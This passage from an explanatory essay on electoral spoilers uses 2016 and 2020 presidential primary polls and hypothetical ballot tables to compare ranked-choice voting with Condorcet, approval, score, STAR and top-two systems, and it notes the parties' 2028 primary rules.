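| National, FairVote, January to February | Trump 43, Cruz 32, Rubio 25 | Cruz | Cruz |
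| National, Public Policy Polling, February 2 to 3 | Rubio 34, Trump 33, Cruz 25 | Cruz and Rubio | Rubio |
| National, NBC News/Wall Street Journal, February 14 to 16 | Cruz 32, Trump 30, Rubio 26 | Cruz and Rubio | Cruz |
| North Carolina, February 14 to 16 | Trump 37, Cruz 26, Rubio 26 | Rubio | Rubio or Trump |
| South Carolina, February 14 to 15 | Trump 40, Rubio 28, Cruz 22 | Neither | Trump |
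| Florida, February 24 to 25 | Trump 51, Rubio 33, Cruz 11 | Neither | Trump |

With the full field of candidates, Trump led five of the six polls in the table, and Cruz led the other, from NBC News/Wall Street Journal. RCV could have produced a different winner in three of the five that Trump led. Of the 11 polls in which a rival led Trump head-to-head, ten included a three-way race, and Trump led the full field in nine of those ten. In seven of the nine, a rival who could beat Trump was clearly in the top two of the three-way race. RCV would therefore have prevented most of these vote splits from deciding the winner, even though the candidates were strong.

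Ranked-choice voting could have failed in North Carolina. Rubio led Trump head-to-head by 49 percent to 43 and Cruz by 42 to 29, which made him the Condorcet winner among the three. But he and Cruz were tied for second place. If the count had eliminated Cruz, Rubio would probably have won. If it had eliminated Rubio, Trump would have faced Cruz, whom he led by 43 percent to 42. Cruz would then have been a strong spoiler, and his supporters who preferred Rubio to Trump would have had a reason to rank Rubio first.

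Rubio was the candidate most exposed to this kind of center squeeze. In the Georgia simulation, he started less than one point ahead of Cruz. In Tennessee, Douglas and colleagues found the two in a dead heat for second place, and found that Rubio would beat Trump in the final round while Cruz only might.

Cruz was safer from elimination nationally because he usually had more first-choice support than Rubio, and in the early March polls he would have reached the final round. He was more vulnerable in states like New Hampshire. In an early December poll there, Cruz led Trump 44 percent to 41 head-to-head, while Rubio only tied Trump, but Cruz came third in the three-way race.

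Kasich was the most likely of the three to go out early, but there is less reason to think this would have saved Trump. Maskin and Sen's hypothetical primary shows why:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Cruz |
| 35% | Cruz | Kasich | Trump |
| 25% | Kasich | Cruz | Trump |

Kasich is the Condorcet winner because he beats both rivals head-to-head, but he has the fewest first choices, so an RCV count eliminates him. His votes then help Cruz beat Trump 60 to 40. For Trump to win, more than 10 points of Kasich's 25 would have to come from voters who ranked Trump second instead of Cruz.

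It is also doubtful that Kasich was the Condorcet winner among real Republicans. He led Trump in the NBC News/Wall Street Journal poll and among voters in Ohio, his home state, but trailed him among voters in Missouri and by 31 points in Quinnipiac's national poll. Quinnipiac did find Kasich ahead of Hillary Clinton in a general election, 47 percent to 39, while Trump trailed her. But much of Kasich's support against Clinton came from outside the party, and a ranked-choice Republican primary would not have counted it.

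## The 2020 Democratic primaries

Both moderate and progressive Democrats complained about vote splitting in 2020. In February, Senator Bernie Sanders led the field with about 30 percent support. Many moderates feared that Joe Biden, Pete Buttigieg, Amy Klobuchar and Michael Bloomberg would split the votes of everyone to his right and let him win the nomination. Then Biden won ten of the 14 states that voted on Super Tuesday, March 3, and some Sanders supporters blamed Elizabeth Warren, the other leading progressive, for splitting the left.

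Democrats divide delegates in proportion to votes, but only among candidates who get at least 15 percent in a state or district. They don't use the winner-take-all rules that helped Trump in 2016.

### The moderates in February

First-choice support looked like a vote split between Bloomberg and Biden. In Marist Poll's *U.S. Presidential Primaries, Feb 2020* (2020), Sanders had 31 percent, Bloomberg 19, Biden 15 and Warren 12, so Bloomberg and Biden together had 34 percent, more than Sanders.

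But Sanders also led when pollsters offered only two names. In a mid-February poll for Yahoo News, YouGov found him ahead of Biden by 48 percent to 44, Buttigieg by 54 to 37 and Klobuchar by 54 to 33. He also led Bloomberg and, narrowly, Warren. On these figures Sanders was the Condorcet winner, and the moderates could not have beaten him by uniting behind any one of their candidates. But his lead over Biden was small, and only some of the 1,530 adults polled planned to vote in a Democratic primary, so Biden could have been level or slightly ahead.

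A ranked poll of 825 likely primary voters on February 25 and 26 produced the same result. In FairVote's *Democratic Primary 2020 Poll, February 28* (2020), only 28 percent ranked Sanders first, but 62 percent ranked him in their top three, and he won a majority against every rival head-to-head.

Biden won South Carolina on February 29, several rivals withdrew, and he then won most of the Super Tuesday states. A Reuters/Ipsos poll taken just afterward had him beating Sanders 55 percent to 45 percent in a two-person race, according to KVIA's *Why Warren supporters will split between Biden and Sanders*. A Morning Consult poll on March 5, reported by The Washington Times (2020), had Biden ahead 54 percent to 38 percent.

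The smaller field can't explain this swing, because pollsters in February had already asked about a two-person race. Unless their polls were badly off, many voters changed their minds about Biden and Sanders. The moderates were therefore probably wrong that a majority opposed Sanders in February but was split among his rivals. By Super Tuesday such a majority seems to have existed, and it could have lost many delegates if the field had stayed divided.

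### Warren's vote on Super Tuesday

Walker (2020), in *Why Elizabeth Warren’s withdrawal is not the silver bullet*, calculated that if Warren had left earlier and all her supporters had gone to Sanders, Biden would have won five states instead of ten. That is the most her departure could have done. In the five states where Biden's lead over Sanders was smaller than Warren's vote, the flip condition gives the net lean toward Sanders that her voters would have needed:

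| State | Biden's lead over Sanders, in points | Warren's share of the vote | Net lean needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 0.9 | 15.6% | 6% |
| Massachusetts | 6.8 | 21.4% | 32% |
| Texas | 4.7 | 11.4% | 41% |
| Minnesota | 8.8 | 15.4% | 57% |
| Oklahoma | 13.2 | 13.4% | 99% |

Walker reports a Morning Consult survey, taken shortly before the withdrawals, in which 40 percent of Warren's supporters named Sanders as their second choice and 16 percent named Biden. That net lean of 24 percentage points toward Sanders was enough to flip Maine but no other state.

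Another 28 percent named Buttigieg or Klobuchar, who had both left the race by Super Tuesday. If those voters had split evenly between Biden and Sanders, the net lean would still have been 24 points toward Sanders. If they had all gone to Biden, the net lean would have been 4 points toward Biden, and even Maine would not have flipped. For Sanders to win Massachusetts, his share of those 28 points would have had to exceed Biden's by at least 8, although Buttigieg and Klobuchar had both endorsed Biden.

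Business Insider quotes a tweet by Trump claiming that Sanders would easily have won Massachusetts, Minnesota and Texas without Warren in the race. The survey doesn't support this claim for any of the three states. But the survey was national, and Warren's voters in Massachusetts, her home state, may have had different second choices from her supporters elsewhere.

Polls taken after Super Tuesday don't support the claim either. With Warren included, Reuters/Ipsos had Biden at 40 percent, Sanders at 30 and Warren at 11. When respondents were asked to choose between only Biden and Sanders, each man gained 15 points. Those gains include people who had backed minor candidates or nobody, so they don't isolate Warren's supporters, but Sanders didn't close the gap with Biden. After Warren left the race, another Reuters/Ipsos poll found that Biden gained support and Sanders did not, according to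 Lincoln Daily News' *Biden, not Sanders, gains in popularity after Warren drops out*.

Some of Warren's supporters had probably already left her. Dunitz (2023), in *The Novel Electoral System*, writes that progressive organizations urged people to unite behind Sanders before Super Tuesday and that many voters did so for tactical reasons. As with Bankhead's supporters in Montana, this probably made the remaining voters' net lean smaller than the survey suggests.

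### How far second choices crossed ideological lines

Both complaints assume that voters stay in an ideological "lane", with Sanders and Warren in one and the moderates in the other, but voters' second choices fit this idea only loosely. In the Morning Consult survey, 44 percent of Warren's supporters named Biden, Buttigieg or Klobuchar as their second choice, while 40 percent named Sanders.

Many of Biden's supporters also had a progressive as their second choice. In a Morning Consult poll from September 2019, 26 percent of them named Sanders and 24 percent named Warren, as Fortune (2019) reported. In January, Pew Research Center's *The Democratic nomination contest* (2020) still found no clear second choice among Biden's supporters, although many Sanders and Warren supporters named each other's candidate. Dunitz adds that many Bloomberg voters in FairVote's ranked poll put Sanders ahead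 of Biden.

Ideology did matter in the Super Tuesday exit polls. Warren won 19 percent of voters who called themselves very liberal and 6 percent of moderates and conservatives, and Sanders also did better among very liberal voters. But Warren did best among white women with college degrees, where Biden had 32 percent, Warren 25 and Sanders 20. Warren and Biden also did better among Democrats than among independents, while Sanders did better among independents. A Warren voter who cared about party loyalty might easily have preferred Biden to Sanders.

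### Withdrawal as a substitute for ranked ballots

Buttigieg and Klobuchar withdrew after South Carolina and endorsed Biden on the Monday before Super Tuesday. *What Super Tuesday data tells us about who voted and why* (Rep. Sylvia Garcia's office, 2020) reports that the endorsements helped Biden win states such as Minnesota, where many supporters of Klobuchar, their home-state senator, switched to him. Bloomberg left the day after Super Tuesday and also endorsed Biden. Warren left a day later without endorsing anyone.

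The 2020 withdrawals worked like an informal ranked-choice count. Trailing candidates dropped out one after another, and their supporters moved to someone still in the race. But a ranked-choice count eliminates candidates based on first-choice votes, while the 2020 candidates had to decide for themselves when to leave, based on polls, money and their own ambitions. The moderates narrowed their field within a few days, which Trump's Republican rivals had failed to do in 2016.

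Klobuchar's endorsement of Biden may also have persuaded voters who would otherwise have ranked Sanders second. A ranked ballot only transfers a preference that the voter already has, so we can't infer from Biden's gains after the withdrawals what ranked ballots would have shown if every candidate had stayed in.

Withdrawal has a further limitation, which is that it comes too late for anyone who has already voted.

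### Votes for candidates who had left

Richie and colleagues counted 3,010,892 votes for Democratic candidates who had withdrawn before the state's primary day, or 8.2 percent of the 36.9 million votes cast. Another 1,448,695 votes (3.9 percent) went to active candidates who won no delegates from them. Together, these two groups made up about one vote in eight.

Votes for withdrawn candidates were most common among early voters. In Washington, which votes by mail, more than 33 percent of early ballots went to candidates who had withdrawn by primary day, about five times the rate among later ballots. According to Johnson and Germer (2022), in *Ranking Presidents*, Biden won the state by roughly 20,000 votes, and nearly a quarter of all voters chose a candidate who had withdrawn. If those voters had leaned toward Sanders over Biden by a net of about 5 percent, Sanders would have finished first.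 But they had backed moderates as well as Warren, so their second choices could just as plausibly have widened Biden's lead.

Johnson and Germer wrongly describe all three million as people whose candidate dropped out while their ballot was waiting to be counted. The total also includes people who voted weeks or months after their candidate had left, some of them presumably on purpose. Some votes for withdrawn candidates still counted. Johnson and Germer note that Bloomberg won delegates in Puerto Rico in July, four months after ending his campaign.

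With choose-one ballots, early voters still have to either wait or risk wasting their vote if their candidate drops out. Ranking a second candidate removes most of that risk.

### What a spoiler can do under proportional rules

Putting somebody else in first place would have mattered less in Washington than it sounds. Biden received 46 delegates there and Sanders 43, so a small change in the vote would have moved only a few of them. Super Tuesday as a whole is similar. By Walker's early count, Biden had 627 delegates, Sanders 551 and Warren 64. If Sanders had received every one of Warren's delegates, he would still have trailed 627 to 615. (Warren's votes in places where she fell short of 15 percent would have earned somebody delegates too, but by no means only Sanders.)

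Dunitz concludes that ranked ballots lack one of their usual benefits, preventing spoilers, in Democratic primaries because the party divides delegates proportionally. This overlooks candidates who finish just below the threshold for winning delegates.

Suppose Sanders has 32 percent of the vote, Biden has 26, and Warren, Bloomberg and Buttigieg have 14 each. Only Sanders and Biden qualify for delegates, so Sanders gets 32/58, or 55 percent, of them. If Buttigieg is removed and 8 of his 14 points go to Biden, 3 to Sanders and 3 to Bloomberg, then Bloomberg has 17 percent and also qualifies. Sanders's vote rises to 35 percent, but his share of the delegates falls to 35/86, or 41 percent.

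Removing Buttigieg wouldn't change the order of the other candidates in this example, so he isn't a spoiler by the usual test. But his presence determines whether Sanders wins a majority of the state's delegates, and if enough states looked like this, it could determine the nomination. The removal test therefore has to cover the whole series of primaries, which makes it much harder to carry out because each result affects how people vote in later states.

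First place in an early state also brings publicity, even when the delegate counts are nearly equal. In Iowa, Sanders won the most votes both before and after caucus-goers had a chance to switch candidates. But Buttigieg led by a tiny margin in "state delegate equivalents", the measure that most news organizations used, and many headlines named him the winner.

### Ranked ballots with a 15 percent threshold

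Five state Democratic parties used ranked ballots in 2020. Alaska, Hawaii, Kansas and Wyoming gave them to all voters, while Nevada gave them to early voters, who made up 70 percent of its participants. More than 280,000 people used them. All five states had previously held caucuses, in which supporters of a candidate below 15 percent could move to another candidate's group. Ranking let voters make the same switch on their ballots.

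The count eliminates candidates as RCV does, but it stops as soon as every remaining candidate has at least 15 percent of the vote. Those candidates, whether there are two or five, then divide the delegates in proportion to their votes.

Ranked ballots would therefore not have done everything the withdrawals did. If Biden, Buttigieg and Bloomberg had each finished a state's count with 16 percent, all three would have kept their votes and taken delegates, and they would have had to reach an agreement at the convention. Dunitz also points out that a withdrawn candidate who stays above the threshold can still collect delegates.

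In Alaska, 19,759 people voted. Biden had 49.9 percent of first choices and Sanders 39.3 percent. Of the 2,133 ballots that ranked someone else first, 972 transferred to Biden, 991 to Sanders and 170 to neither. Because the transfers split almost evenly, Biden's share of the two leaders' combined vote only fell from 56.0 percent to 55.3 percent. The transfers mainly benefited the 1,963 people whose votes would otherwise not have counted toward any candidate's delegates.

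These contests provide almost no evidence about strong spoilers. Biden was the presumptive nominee before the first of the four fully ranked contests, and by the time Kansas and Hawaii reported results he was the only candidate still campaigning. In Alaska, Warren had 7.1 percent of first choices and 8.2 percent after transfers from weaker candidates. Sanders could have been a spoiler there only if an eliminated candidate would have beaten Biden head-to-head, which would have required nearly every voter who didn't rank Biden first to prefer that candidate to Biden. Nevada voted while the race was still open, but it combined its ranked ballots with in-person caucuses, where people could switch candidates after seeing whom others in the room supported.

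The order of elimination can still cause trouble when several candidates are just below 15 percent. Dunitz, who helped run the 2020 primary for Democrats living abroad, shows this with first-choice totals adapted from that contest and invented lower rankings. Thirteen delegates are at stake:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,139 | A | T | B | C |
| 9,059 | B | T | C | A |
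| 5,730 | C | A | T | B |
| 2,056 | T | C | B | A |

A, B and C have the votes that Sanders, Biden and Warren received, and T stands for all the other candidates. C starts with 14.3 percent. T is eliminated first, and ballots transferred from T raise C to 19.5 percent, so A gets seven delegates and B and C get three each.

Now suppose another 3,675 people vote, all with the same ranking as T's other supporters. T now has 5,731 votes, one more than C, so C is eliminated first and its ballots go to A. T is still below 15 percent and is eliminated next. T's ballots rank C second, but C is already out, so they go to B. A ends with nine delegates, B with four and C with none. If the extra voters had stayed home, C, their second choice, would have won three delegates.

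T is a spoiler in terms of delegates, because removing T from the larger election would give C 26 percent of the vote and three delegates. T has the same effect as D in the earlier four-candidate examples. The example proves only that the problem is possible, since the margin is a single vote and real supporters of "everyone else" would never all agree on a second choice.

The threshold also creates an unusual reason for favorite betrayal. A Sanders supporter who expected him to clear 15 percent easily might have ranked Warren first to help her qualify, knowing that the vote would probably pass to Sanders if she failed. In a small contest, a candidate who reaches the threshold can gain two delegates at once, while the same votes might add only one to Sanders's total. Dunitz warns that this tactic could easily backfire. To try it, voters would also need accurate polls of their own state.

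In *How Not to Tabulate the 2028 US Democratic Primary*, Dunitz goes further and advises the party against this method. Simulations using ballots from real American RCV elections sometimes gave more delegates to a candidate who loses every head-to-head comparison than to some of that candidate's rivals. Such a candidate can still deserve many delegates under a proportional rule. If 40 percent of voters love a candidate and the other 60 percent rank that candidate last, the candidate loses every comparison, but the supporters are still entitled to about 40 percent of the delegates. The more serious finding is that adding rankings did not, overall, bring the division of delegates closer to what voters wanted.

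### The rules for 2028

Neither national party has moved toward ranked ballots for 2028. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Representative Jamie Raskin, the pollster Celinda Lake and FairVote's lobbying arm had made the case for ranked ballots to Democratic Party officials, including the national chair, Ken Martin.

In May 2026, however, the party's Rules and Bylaws Committee voted 28 to 14 to add new restrictions, according to Budion (2026), in *Maine Democrats may be unable to rank presidential primary*. The restrictions would have barred voters from expressing more than one preference. Where state law required ranked ballots anyway, the party would have counted only first choices. Democrats in Washington, D.C., objected that people would rank a long shot first, expecting their vote to transfer, and then lose it.

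Ballotpedia's *Democratic National Committee votes against proposed limitation on ranked-choice voting* quotes the committee's co-chair, Jim Roosevelt, as arguing that RCV is a winner-take-all system and so doesn't suit contests that allocate delegates proportionally. But the same committee had unanimously approved the 2020 plans, which solved that problem by stopping the count once every remaining candidate had at least 15 percent. Dunitz's examples would have been a better argument against RCV.

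After a backlash, the full national committee dropped the restrictions when it adopted its 2028 rules in Austin on August 15 (Frontloading HQ, 2026). *DNC Backs Down on Ranked Choice Voting Ban After Backlash* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that Frank Leone, who had proposed the restrictions, offered the amendment that restored the 2024 wording. State parties can therefore still propose ranked ballots, but nothing encourages them to. Only Maine used them in 2024. Maine and Washington, D.C., are the only places that legally require them in presidential primaries.

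Republicans are more firmly opposed. *It's Official* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that the Republican National Committee has already adopted a ban. The Maine GOP had earlier announced that it would allocate its delegates by first-round totals alone, even if the state counted later rounds. Republicans are therefore less likely than Democrats to hold a ranked primary, although their 2016 contest supplied the best-known argument for one.

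## Choosing a rule that resists strong spoilers

Strong spoilers can change the winner under both plurality and RCV. Some reformers blame ranked ballots themselves and want voters to rate the candidates instead. They often cite a theorem that the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one ranking for the whole group. He proved that with three or more candidates, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

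1. If every voter prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
2. The group's order of A and B depends only on how voters order those two, wherever they place anyone else. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
3. No single voter's ranking always decides the group's.

The theorem also limits rules that only pick a winner. Suppose some rule never had a spoiler. We could then remove losers one at a time until the winner faced a single rival, and the winner would still win. So the winner of the full race would have to win a two-way race against every rival. Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, give an example of 100 voters where nobody can do that if majorities decide two-way races:

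| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | X | Y | Z |
| 34 | Y | Z | X |
| 31 | Z | X | Y |

Suppose X beats Y 66 to 34, Y beats Z 69 to 31, and Z beats X 65 to 35. If a rule elects X, Y is a spoiler, because Z would beat X without Y in the race. Similarly, Z is a spoiler if the rule elects Y, and X is a spoiler if it elects Z. Arrow's theorem shows that deciding two-way races by something other than majority vote doesn't help, unless the rule gives one voter all the power or ignores unanimous preferences.

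Every reasonable ranked rule therefore has a spoiler in some election. But the theorem does not establish how often this happens, and Arrow stressed that he had proved only that every system can work badly at times. Ranked rules differ a great deal in which elections they handle badly.

### Condorcet rules

A Condorcet rule elects the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every rival head-to-head, whenever there is one. It would therefore have elected Montroll in Burlington and Begich in Alaska's special election. A Condorcet winner still beats every remaining rival after any loser leaves the race, so a Condorcet rule can have a spoiler only when there is no Condorcet winner. Leaving ties aside, this means that majority preferences form a cycle.

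Condorcet rules differ in how they resolve cycles. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. In the example above, that is X, who gets 35 votes in the loss to Z, while Y and Z get 34 and 31 in their defeats. In a cycle, Black's method instead elects the candidate with the most Borda points, which is Y, with 103 points to X's 101 and Z's 96.

The choice of rule can determine whether even a weak spoiler changes the result. Suppose a fourth candidate joins the race, whom X's 35 supporters rank second and everyone else ranks last. Nobody ranks the newcomer first, the newcomer loses head-to-head to every rival, and X, Y and Z still form a cycle. But under Black's method the winner changes from Y to X, who now has 201 Borda points to Y's 168. Minimax elects X with or without the newcomer.

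Holliday and Pacuit designed a rule called Split Cycle to prevent the spoiler effects they consider unfair. It discards the narrowest head-to-head win in each cycle, then elects whoever remains undefeated. Here it discards Z's win over X and elects X. Y is still a spoiler by the removal test, since Z would win without Y. Holliday and Pacuit accept this because 69 of the 100 voters prefer Y to Z. Split Cycle sometimes leaves several candidates undefeated, so it needs a tiebreaker.

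Cycles seem to be rare in real elections. Besides the American evidence, Foley and Maskin cite 155 elections in New South Wales, Australia, in which nobody had a majority of first choices. All but one had a Condorcet winner. A theorem by the economist Duncan Black helps explain this. If candidates stand along a line from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the farther they are from the voter's favorite in either direction, the median voter's favorite beats every other candidate one-on-one. Any candidate to the right of that favorite loses the votes of the median voter and everyone to the median voter's left, who together make up more than half. Any candidate to the left loses a majority in the same way.

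### The case for electing the Condorcet winner

Foley and Maskin argue that a Condorcet rule respects the will of the majority, favors compromise and satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The last claim is true only when a Condorcet winner exists, as their example of a cycle shows.

Their most interesting argument concerns candidates who never run. Rob Portman, a traditional Republican senator from Ohio, retired in 2022 instead of facing a primary he would probably have lost to a candidate backed by Trump. Foley and Maskin guess how Ohioans would have ranked Portman, running as an independent, against the actual nominees, the Republican JD Vance and the Democrat Tim Ryan:

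| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | Vance | Portman | Ryan |
| 38% | Ryan | Portman | Vance |
| 9% | Portman | Vance | Ryan |
| 7% | Portman | Ryan | Vance |

RCV eliminates Portman first and elects Vance over Ryan, 55 to 45. Ryan is a strong spoiler, because without him Portman would have beaten Vance 54 to 46. Portman would also have beaten Ryan 62 to 38. If candidates like Portman stay out because they expect to lose, the low failure rates measured in American elections make RCV look better than it is.

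It is still only a guess about one race, and it assumes that every voter ranks all three candidates, an assumption that exaggerated the advantage of Condorcet rules in the simulations by McCune and colleagues. Portman would have won with 16 percent of first choices, the kind of result that defenders of RCV object to.

Foley and Maskin suggest changing the ballot to deal with both problems. The top three candidates in an open primary would go to a general election, where voters would answer three questions, one for each pair of candidates, such as "Ryan or Portman?" Voters would never name a first choice, and election officials could report the head-to-head totals. The limit of three matters because five candidates would require ten questions.

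### Strategy under Condorcet rules

Condorcet rules give voters an incentive to bury a rival, or rank them insincerely low, which never works under RCV. Foley and Maskin show how Peltola's supporters could have done this in Alaska's August 2022 election. Begich, the Condorcet winner, beat Palin head-to-head largely because many of Peltola's supporters ranked him second. If Peltola supporters making up 12 percent of all voters had moved Begich from second to last, Palin would have beaten him, creating a cycle, and Black's method would have elected Peltola.

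Maskin and Robinette have a rule meant to stop this. If there is a cycle, the rule gives each candidate a diversity score, which is the number of different rankings that put that candidate first and are each shared by at least 5 percent of voters. It then drops the candidate with the lowest score. The idea is that a moderate's supporters disagree about who comes second, while an extreme candidate's supporters mostly agree. After the burying in Alaska, Palin scores 2 and the others 3, so Palin is dropped and Begich still beats Peltola.

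That protection looks fragile, because one of Begich's three groups, the voters who ranked only him, was just 6 percent of the electorate. If slightly more than 1 percent of voters had moved from that group to another of his groups, his score would have fallen to 2. The tiebreaker, fewest first choices, would then have eliminated him instead of Palin, and the burying would have worked.

Condorcet rules can also fail the sincere favorite criterion, which requires that voters never need to rank another candidate above their favorite. In the 100-voter cycle, minimax elects X, the worst result for Y's 34 supporters. As long as all 34 rank Y first, X wins however they rank the other two. If five of them instead rank Z first and Y second, Z's worst defeat becomes the smallest and Z wins. If 20 of them do so, Z becomes the Condorcet winner and wins under any Condorcet rule.

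Black's method fails in a similar way. It elects Y, whom Z's 31 supporters rank last. Those voters can make X the Condorcet winner by ranking X first.

But this kind of favorite betrayal depends on a cycle. When there is a Condorcet winner, ranking a second choice above a favorite does nothing by itself, because it doesn't change how either of them compares with the Condorcet winner. Palin's and Wright's supporters could have ranked their favorites first and still elected Begich and Montroll. Voters would have to combine betrayal with burying to gain anything from it.

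### Approval, score and STAR voting

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rated ballots because voters judge each candidate separately. Under approval voting, voters mark as many candidates as they like, and the one with the most marks wins. Under score voting, they give each candidate a number, here from 0 to 5, and the highest total wins. STAR voting uses the same 0 to 5 ballot but adds an automatic final round between the two candidates with the highest totals. The finalist whom more voters scored higher wins.

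Under approval voting, the same rankings can elect any of the three candidates, depending on how many candidates each voter approves. In the 100-voter Burlington example, the 37 Republicans and 34 Progressives rank the Democrat second, and the 29 Democrats rank the Progressive second. If everyone approves only their favorite, approval voting works like plurality and the Republican wins with 37. If everyone also approves their second choice, the Democrat wins with 100, against 63 for the Progressive. The Progressive wins if all the Democrats approve two candidates but only a third of the other voters do.

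The results under score and STAR voting also depend on the scores voters give their second choices. In this table, every voter gives their favorite a 5 and their last choice a 0.

| Points for the Democrat from Republicans | Points for the Democrat from Progressives | Points for the Progressive from Democrats | Totals (Rep., Dem., Prog.) | Score winner | STAR winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 185, 321, 257 | Democrat | Democrat |
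| 1 | 1 | 4 | 185, 216, 286 | Progressive | Democrat |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 185, 179, 286 | Progressive | Progressive |

In the middle row, the final round corrects for the Democrats' generous scoring, because 66 voters score the Democrat above the Progressive. In the bottom row, the Republican narrowly beats the Democrat into the final and loses to the Progressive. This is much like the center squeeze under RCV, but it happens only because other parties' voters give the Democrat so few points.

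Approval and score voting both meet the sincere favorite criterion. Giving a favorite the top mark adds to that candidate's total and takes nothing from anyone else's. A voter who wants to help a second choice can give that candidate the top mark too.

STAR voting doesn't meet the criterion, because a favorite can keep a second choice out of the final. Suppose 100 voters give these scores:

| Voters | A | B | C |
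|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 45 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

A has 310 points, C has 305 and B has 240, so A and C are the finalists and C wins 65 to 35. Even if A's 35 supporters give B a 5 as well, B reaches only 275 and still misses the final. But if they also lower A to 3, A falls to 240. B then faces C in the final and wins 55 to 45.

A is also a spoiler here, since B would beat C without A. If the scores stay the same, only the losing finalist can be a spoiler under STAR, because removing any other loser leaves the same final. This resembles the runner-up rule for three-candidate RCV races, but the STAR result holds for any number of candidates.

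### Whether rated ballots get rid of spoilers

Approval and score voting never have spoilers under the strict removal test, because removing a loser from the ballots leaves every other total unchanged. But the test assumes that voters would have marked the remaining candidates the same way, which is less plausible for ratings than for rankings. A voter who prefers the Democrat to the Progressive presumably still does when the Republican leaves, but whether that voter approves of the Progressive may well depend on whether the Republican is running.

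Suppose all 29 Democrats in the Burlington example also approve the Progressive, to keep the Republican out. Fifteen of the 37 Republicans also approve the Democrat, and the Progressives approve nobody else. The Progressive wins with 63 approvals, against 44 for the Democrat and 37 for the Republican.

If we remove the Republican from those ballots, the Progressive still wins 63 to 44. But in a real two-way race, Democratic voters would have no reason to approve both candidates, since that would cancel out their vote, and Republican voters would all have a reason to approve the Democrat. If everyone voted that way, the Democrat would win 66 to 34. The Republican's presence would therefore have changed the winner, just as it did under RCV.

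Score voting has the same difficulty if voters rescale their scores depending on who is running. A voter who gives the Democrat 5, the Progressive 4 and the Republican 0 might well lower the Progressive's score to 0 if the Republican left the race. Approval and score voting are spoiler-free only to the extent that voters judge candidates by a fixed standard, and voters who want to influence the result have a reason to change their standard when the candidates change.

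Approval voting also creates a dilemma for the supporters of two allied candidates. Suppose 45 voters support an opponent, 30 support A and 25 support B, and A's and B's supporters all prefer either ally to the opponent. If they all approve both allies, A and B tie at 55. If 11 of A's supporters then withhold approval from B, B falls to 44 and A wins with 55. B's supporters can do the same to A, but if 11 on each side withhold approval, both allies fall to 44 and the opponent wins with 45.

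Each group has a reason to withhold support from the other's candidate if it expects the other group to cooperate, and vote splitting returns if too many people on both sides withhold support. The problem is worst when the allies are about equally strong, as Cruz and Rubio sometimes were in early 2016. STAR reduces it by letting A's supporters give B a 4, which helps B reach the final, while their ballots still count for A if the two allies meet there. Under RCV, the count eliminates B, and A then wins 55 to 45 if all of B's supporters rank A second. Supporters of either ally can't hurt their favorite by ranking the other second.

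### The case for keeping RCV

That guarantee, called later-no-harm, means that adding a lower choice to a ballot can never make a higher choice lose. RCV satisfies it because a lower choice counts only after everyone ranked above it has been eliminated. Approval, score and STAR don't, because supporting a second choice can help that candidate beat the voter's favorite.

Under Condorcet rules, voters can hurt their favorite by honestly ranking a second choice. In Foley and Maskin's figures for Alaska, 25.5 percent of voters ranked Peltola first and Begich second. If they had all ranked only Peltola, Palin would have beaten Begich by 33.5 percent to 28, creating a cycle. Minimax using margins of defeat would then have elected Peltola. Under that rule, her supporters' honest second choices would have made her lose. Campaigns might respond by telling their supporters to rank only one candidate,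 which would remove the information that a Condorcet rule needs.

RCV satisfies later-no-harm by ignoring those second choices, which is also how it can eliminate a Condorcet winner. A voter's lower rankings can't hurt their favorite, but ranking the favorite first can hurt their second choice. Under approval voting, approving a second choice can make the favorite lose, but adding an approval for the favorite can't help elect someone the voter likes less. Which problem matters more depends partly on which one affects more voters. Openings for favorite betrayal are rare under RCV, which counts in its favor.

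However, later-no-harm may help less in practice than its supporters hope, because many voters rank only one candidate anyway. Some may not know that adding a second choice cannot hurt their first, or may not have a second choice.

RCV's defenders can also point out that survey and ballot evidence suggests voters rarely know enough to vote strategically under it. They can also cite its long record in public elections. Australia has used RCV for more than a century, and San Francisco began using it in 2004. Approval and STAR have much shorter records. Holliday and Pacuit wrote in 2021 that no government elections used Condorcet rules, although private organizations did, and people had run more than 15,000 polls on one online Condorcet service. We know how RCV fails partly because so many places have used it and published the ballots, and its rivals may have problems that nobody has had a chance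 to see.

This is a good reason to experiment with other rules, as Foley and Maskin urge states to do with Condorcet voting, but a weaker reason to prefer RCV where three strong candidates are already expected, because RCV's known weakness matters most there.

### Top-two primaries

Other remedies keep choose-one ballots but change who reaches the general election. In a top-two primary, all candidates appear on one ballot, each voter picks one, and the top two advance regardless of party. A minor candidate then can't split the vote in the general election.

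Votes can still split in the primary of a top-two system. If there are three candidates and voters keep the same preferences in both rounds, the system elects the same person as RCV, so it has the same center squeeze. With more candidates, it protects less against vote splitting than RCV does, because it eliminates everyone below second place at once, without transferring any votes.

California voters approved this system in 2010. According to Local News Matters (2026), Democrats lost a winnable US House seat in San Bernardino two years later, when four Democrats and two Republicans ran and the Republicans took both places in the final. In 2022, so many Republicans ran in a very conservative state Senate district that two Democrats advanced. LAist reports that the state Democratic Party had spent about $50,000 in that race to promote its second candidate.

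The system also encourages campaigns to choose their opponents. In 2018, Gavin Newsom tacitly steered Republicans toward John Cox, whom he considered easier to beat than a fellow Democrat, Antonio Villaraigosa. In 2024, a committee supporting the Democrat Adam Schiff spent millions promoting a Republican, Steve Garvey, to the disadvantage of another Democrat, Katie Porter.

### California's 2026 primary for governor

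California's 2026 race for governor had 61 candidates, including 24 Democrats and 12 Republicans (Ballotpedia, 2026). Rusty Hicks, the state Democratic Party's chair, warned that the Democratic candidates could split their party's vote and let two Republicans advance to the November election (CalMatters, 2026). He urged weaker candidates to drop out but called the chance of two Republicans advancing "relatively low" (NOTUS).

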